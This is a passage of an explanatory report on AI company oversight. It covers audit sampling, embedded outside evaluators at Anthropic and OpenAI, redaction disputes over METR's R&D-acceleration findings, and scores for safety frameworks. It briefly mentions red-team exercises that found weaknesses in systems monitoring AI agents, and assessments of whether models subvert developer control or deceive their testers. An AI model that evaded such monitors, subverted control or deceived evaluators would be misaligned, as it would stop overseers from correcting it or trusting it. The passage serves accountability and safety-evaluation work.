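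An auditor could have found the missing filters the same way, by drawing 1,000 chats at random from all those the models answered and checking whether the filters had run on each.

A small company can check every release, but a large one has to sample. If a company makes 200 releases a year and skips a required step in 20 of them, a random sample of 10 has about two chances in three of including at least one of those 20, and a sample of 22 has about nine in ten. The auditor should choose the sample, since managers who choose it will pick the tidy files.

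Comparing audits with staff reports gives a rough estimate of how many breaches both miss. Suppose that in one year staff report 6 breaches and auditors separately find 8, with 4 on both lists. The auditors found 4 of the 6 breaches that staff reported, or two thirds. If they also found two thirds of all breaches, there were about 12. The two lists together contain 10, so perhaps two more remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because a well-hidden breach is likely to be missing from both lists. The comparison also tests the reporting channel. If auditors find 8 breaches and staff reported none of them, the company should find out why staff didn't report them.

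Even careful auditors can miss a great deal. They can confirm that Ruiz had a 4% limit and applied it, but even a perfect audit will not reveal whether the limit is too generous. Auditors are also employees, and may hesitate to embarrass the chief executive.

### METR at Anthropic

Companies have long let outsiders test a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests miss much of the danger. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't assess from the model alone. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

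In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Its six members have company computers and desks, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto the team's risk analysis, but it can require redactions.

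In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can instead see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude from it. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's work from outside. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review which found that the section on automated research in the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. This shows that an evaluator without formal power can still get a document changed, although correcting an argument is easier for a developer than delaying a model.

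Outsiders can test a company's safeguards in addition to its arguments, and can find weaknesses that the company could not find by checking that it has a monitoring policy. According to METR's list of publications, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood Research published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with similar results.

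### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would detect it.
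- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. The two organizations also intend to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which leads Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, to compare its role to contract work.

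The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the two OpenAI assessors whose terms are best known.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments, with access like that of Anthropic's own assessors | Four claims about whether models subvert control | OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | Two public reports | One public report, with no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
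| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR can say whether its findings depended on it | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information, and Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |
| Who can stop a release | Anthropic's executives | OpenAI's leadership or the board's safety committee | OpenAI's leadership or the board's safety committee |

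Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organization does not have employee-like access. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot.

The restriction on internal models is serious. Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI uses. If Transluce finds that this model deceives its testers, it can tell the company and the board but not the public, even though OpenAI may already be using such a model to help build the next one.

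Assessors also face limits on their conversations with staff. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This discourages employees who might tell an assessor where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees.

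OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027. But Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo Research might be unable to reach a definite conclusion because OpenAI had narrowed the pilot.

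OpenAI may also want time to fix problems before assessors make them public, since the principles it issued in September include such a delay for companies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is normal for a security flaw that attackers could use. It makes less sense when assessors find that the company broke its own policy, because the delay then protects only the company.

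OpenAI's arrangement does have one advantage. Transluce has no power of its own, but it will give its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. It can also complain directly to the committee about access or redactions. The hiring company could get the same advantage by having outside testers send their full report to the board as well as to Ruiz.

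### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's work at Anthropic soon led to a finding that no one could have made from public documents alone. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR had read, was less certain. Its central estimate was slightly under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

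According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The public sentence was literally consistent with that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would have pictured a lower number. The figure of 2 also mattered because Anthropic had explained in April that its threshold for automated AI research referred to a doubling in the rate of progress, although it changed the wording again in July. A company just under such a threshold should publish the estimate and its range, as the hiring company does with its 8% gap.

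In November, METR published its own estimate for October. Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

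Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for METR's full report, and the company declined to share it. His letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asks for a confidential copy by 11 December. According to the letter, Anthropic has called the findings serious and said that it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. Byrne accepts that Anthropic may have good reasons not to publish the material, but argues that these do not prevent it from showing the material to a committee in private.

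Byrne's distinction is a good one because redactions that protect a company from its competitors should not also keep the evidence from everyone who could hold the company to account. A redaction rule could name a regulator or another public body that always receives the unredacted version.

### How independent is an embedded evaluator?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, it has too few people, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would usually have to withdraw.

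Gyges wrote this in September, before METR's team had moved in. The finding about the August report is some evidence against the claim that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticize it, because METR published an unwelcome finding on a sensitive subject. METR is also not obviously short of money, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But six people are a small team for a company of Anthropic's size.

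The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their report. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could decline to invite them again. An evaluator who wants to return may therefore soften the wording of a report without being asked.

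A contract could weaken that incentive by fixing the term at, say, two years and letting the company end it early only if the board agrees and publishes the reason. A law requiring audits would go further. Illinois will require them from 2028, although companies there will still hire the auditors themselves.

Evaluators probably should not have the power to block a release. If they did, they would share responsibility for every release they let through, and might become reluctant to admit that an earlier test had missed something. It is better to have evaluators report what they find and someone else decide, as the hiring company does, provided the findings reach someone who can block the release.

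### Scores for safety frameworks

People without access to a company can still read what it publishes. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI did this for twelve frameworks. They gave a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of their 780 scores (65 per framework), so a company that disagrees can see what to dispute.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The study also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion. Suppose company A scores 60% on roles and 10% on audits, while company B scores 20% and 50%. Each averages 35%, but a company that copied A's roles and B's audits would average 55%.

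| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for the best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The difference is largest for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, while developers are still inventing methods for analyzing AI risks. If so, a developer has less excuse for weak governance than for weak risk estimates, since any company can write down who makes the decisions.

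Go/no-go protocols scored best among the elements of decision-making. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic described such a position in detail, scoring 75%, while Cohere, G42 and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

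The study acknowledges most of its limits. It scores promises, so a careful company that writes little will score badly and can rank below a careless one that writes well. It mainly checks whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Anthropic's 75% for its risk officer, for example, barely reflects the problem that the officer both interprets the rules and approves releases under them. The scores also depend on judgment, so another team might have given a vague sentence 10% instead of 25%.

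The scores also predate the 2026 frameworks. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, dropping its commitment to pause and adding Risk Reports and powers for its Trust. A new score could be higher or lower, depending on how the scorer weighs each change.

Other reviews cover more than the documents. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has used 33 indicators to grade companies' wider safety practices. A newer review, the *OpenAI Report Card*, grades OpenAI's conduct under its October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and was published about a year after that agreement. It covers only one company and does not replace the comparison of twelve frameworks.

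Reviews like the report card are more useful for the facts they collect than for their grades. On control by the nonprofit foundation, the report card finds that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". The agreement required the foundation to add a director who does not also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The foundation did this about six weeks before the deadline, bringing the number of such directors to two out of eleven. Readers can check those facts. The report card also suggests that the appointment looked like a public relations move, but this is an opinion about motives, and the same document says it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission first.

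### Does documentation become a show of compliance?

Critics of this paperwork argue that it can make a company look careful without changing any decision. They say staff learn which words satisfy an auditor, managers sign forms they haven't read, and the file then becomes a reason to trust the release. A company can also gain from an evaluator who never finds anything serious. Gyges thinks that presenting METR as a real check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Apollo Research, itself an embedded evaluator, concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions.

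Despite METR's access, most of its best evidence stayed private, and nothing in the arrangement obliged Anthropic to slow down. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies still decide for themselves what the public learns about their safety incidents. Documentation also takes time, and an evaluator who spends two days a week on forms has only three left for testing.

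People can check a practice only if someone has described it. METR could criticize the wording of the August report because Anthropic had written down both a public claim and a private estimate, so there was something to compare. Because Altman's promise and the terms of access are both public, critics could show that OpenAI's assessors have less access than he promised. Publishing also helps catch smaller mistakes. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and the company reworded them within six weeks.

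Mowshowitz was initially skeptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports but changed his mind after reading how much they disclosed, provided that Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst of it. Readers can't check that from the reports alone, so whistleblowers and evaluators are needed in addition to published documents.

The reply is stronger than the objection, but it applies only to documents that could prove someone wrong. These include the rule "A gap above 4% blocks general release" and an objection recorded in the tester's own words, but not the statement "We take bias seriously." A company can identify these documents by asking whether a reader could learn something from each one that its author would rather hide.

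It can also look at how people use the documents. Suppose the hiring company finds that staff fill in nine forms for every release. In the past year someone opened five of them to settle a question, reverse a decision or investigate a complaint, and nobody has opened the other four since filing them. The company could drop three of those four to save the evaluators time. It should keep the fourth, the instructions for switching off the assistant, and run a drill to test them.
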